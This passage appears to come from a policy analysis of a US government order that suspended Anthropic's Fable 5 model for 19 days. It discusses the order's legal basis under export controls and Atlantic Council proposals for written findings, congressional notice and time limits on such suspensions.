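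The Fable 5 order is harder to defend. Export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it exempts most such decisions from public comment and the usual court review. The controls normally target a particular use, such as building a weapon, whereas this order withdrew a whole service from a whole class of users. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court at the time of the order. The government has published no finding, so the public cannot easily tell whether the order was a sound response to a real danger or partly a way to put pressure on a disfavoured company.

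The drawback of open procedure was that it moved too slowly for an emergency. Biden's administration took 88 days to send its first compulsory survey, and its draft rule was still unfinished when Trump took office almost fifteen months after the order. The Atlantic Council proposes settling the procedure before the next emergency. The Commerce Department would publish the grounds for suspending a model, and Congress would then write them into law. Officials would have to produce a written finding of harm before suspending a model, and congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours. Any suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. This limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 suspension, which lasted 19 days, but Anthropic would have known the longest it had to hold out in negotiations.

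The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI if those results can lead to a shutdown. This is a real possibility because the 2026 measures depend heavily on voluntary disclosure, and Anthropic lost its newest model for 19 days after another company's researchers reported a flaw. A law could reduce the problem by making the most important disclosures compulsory.
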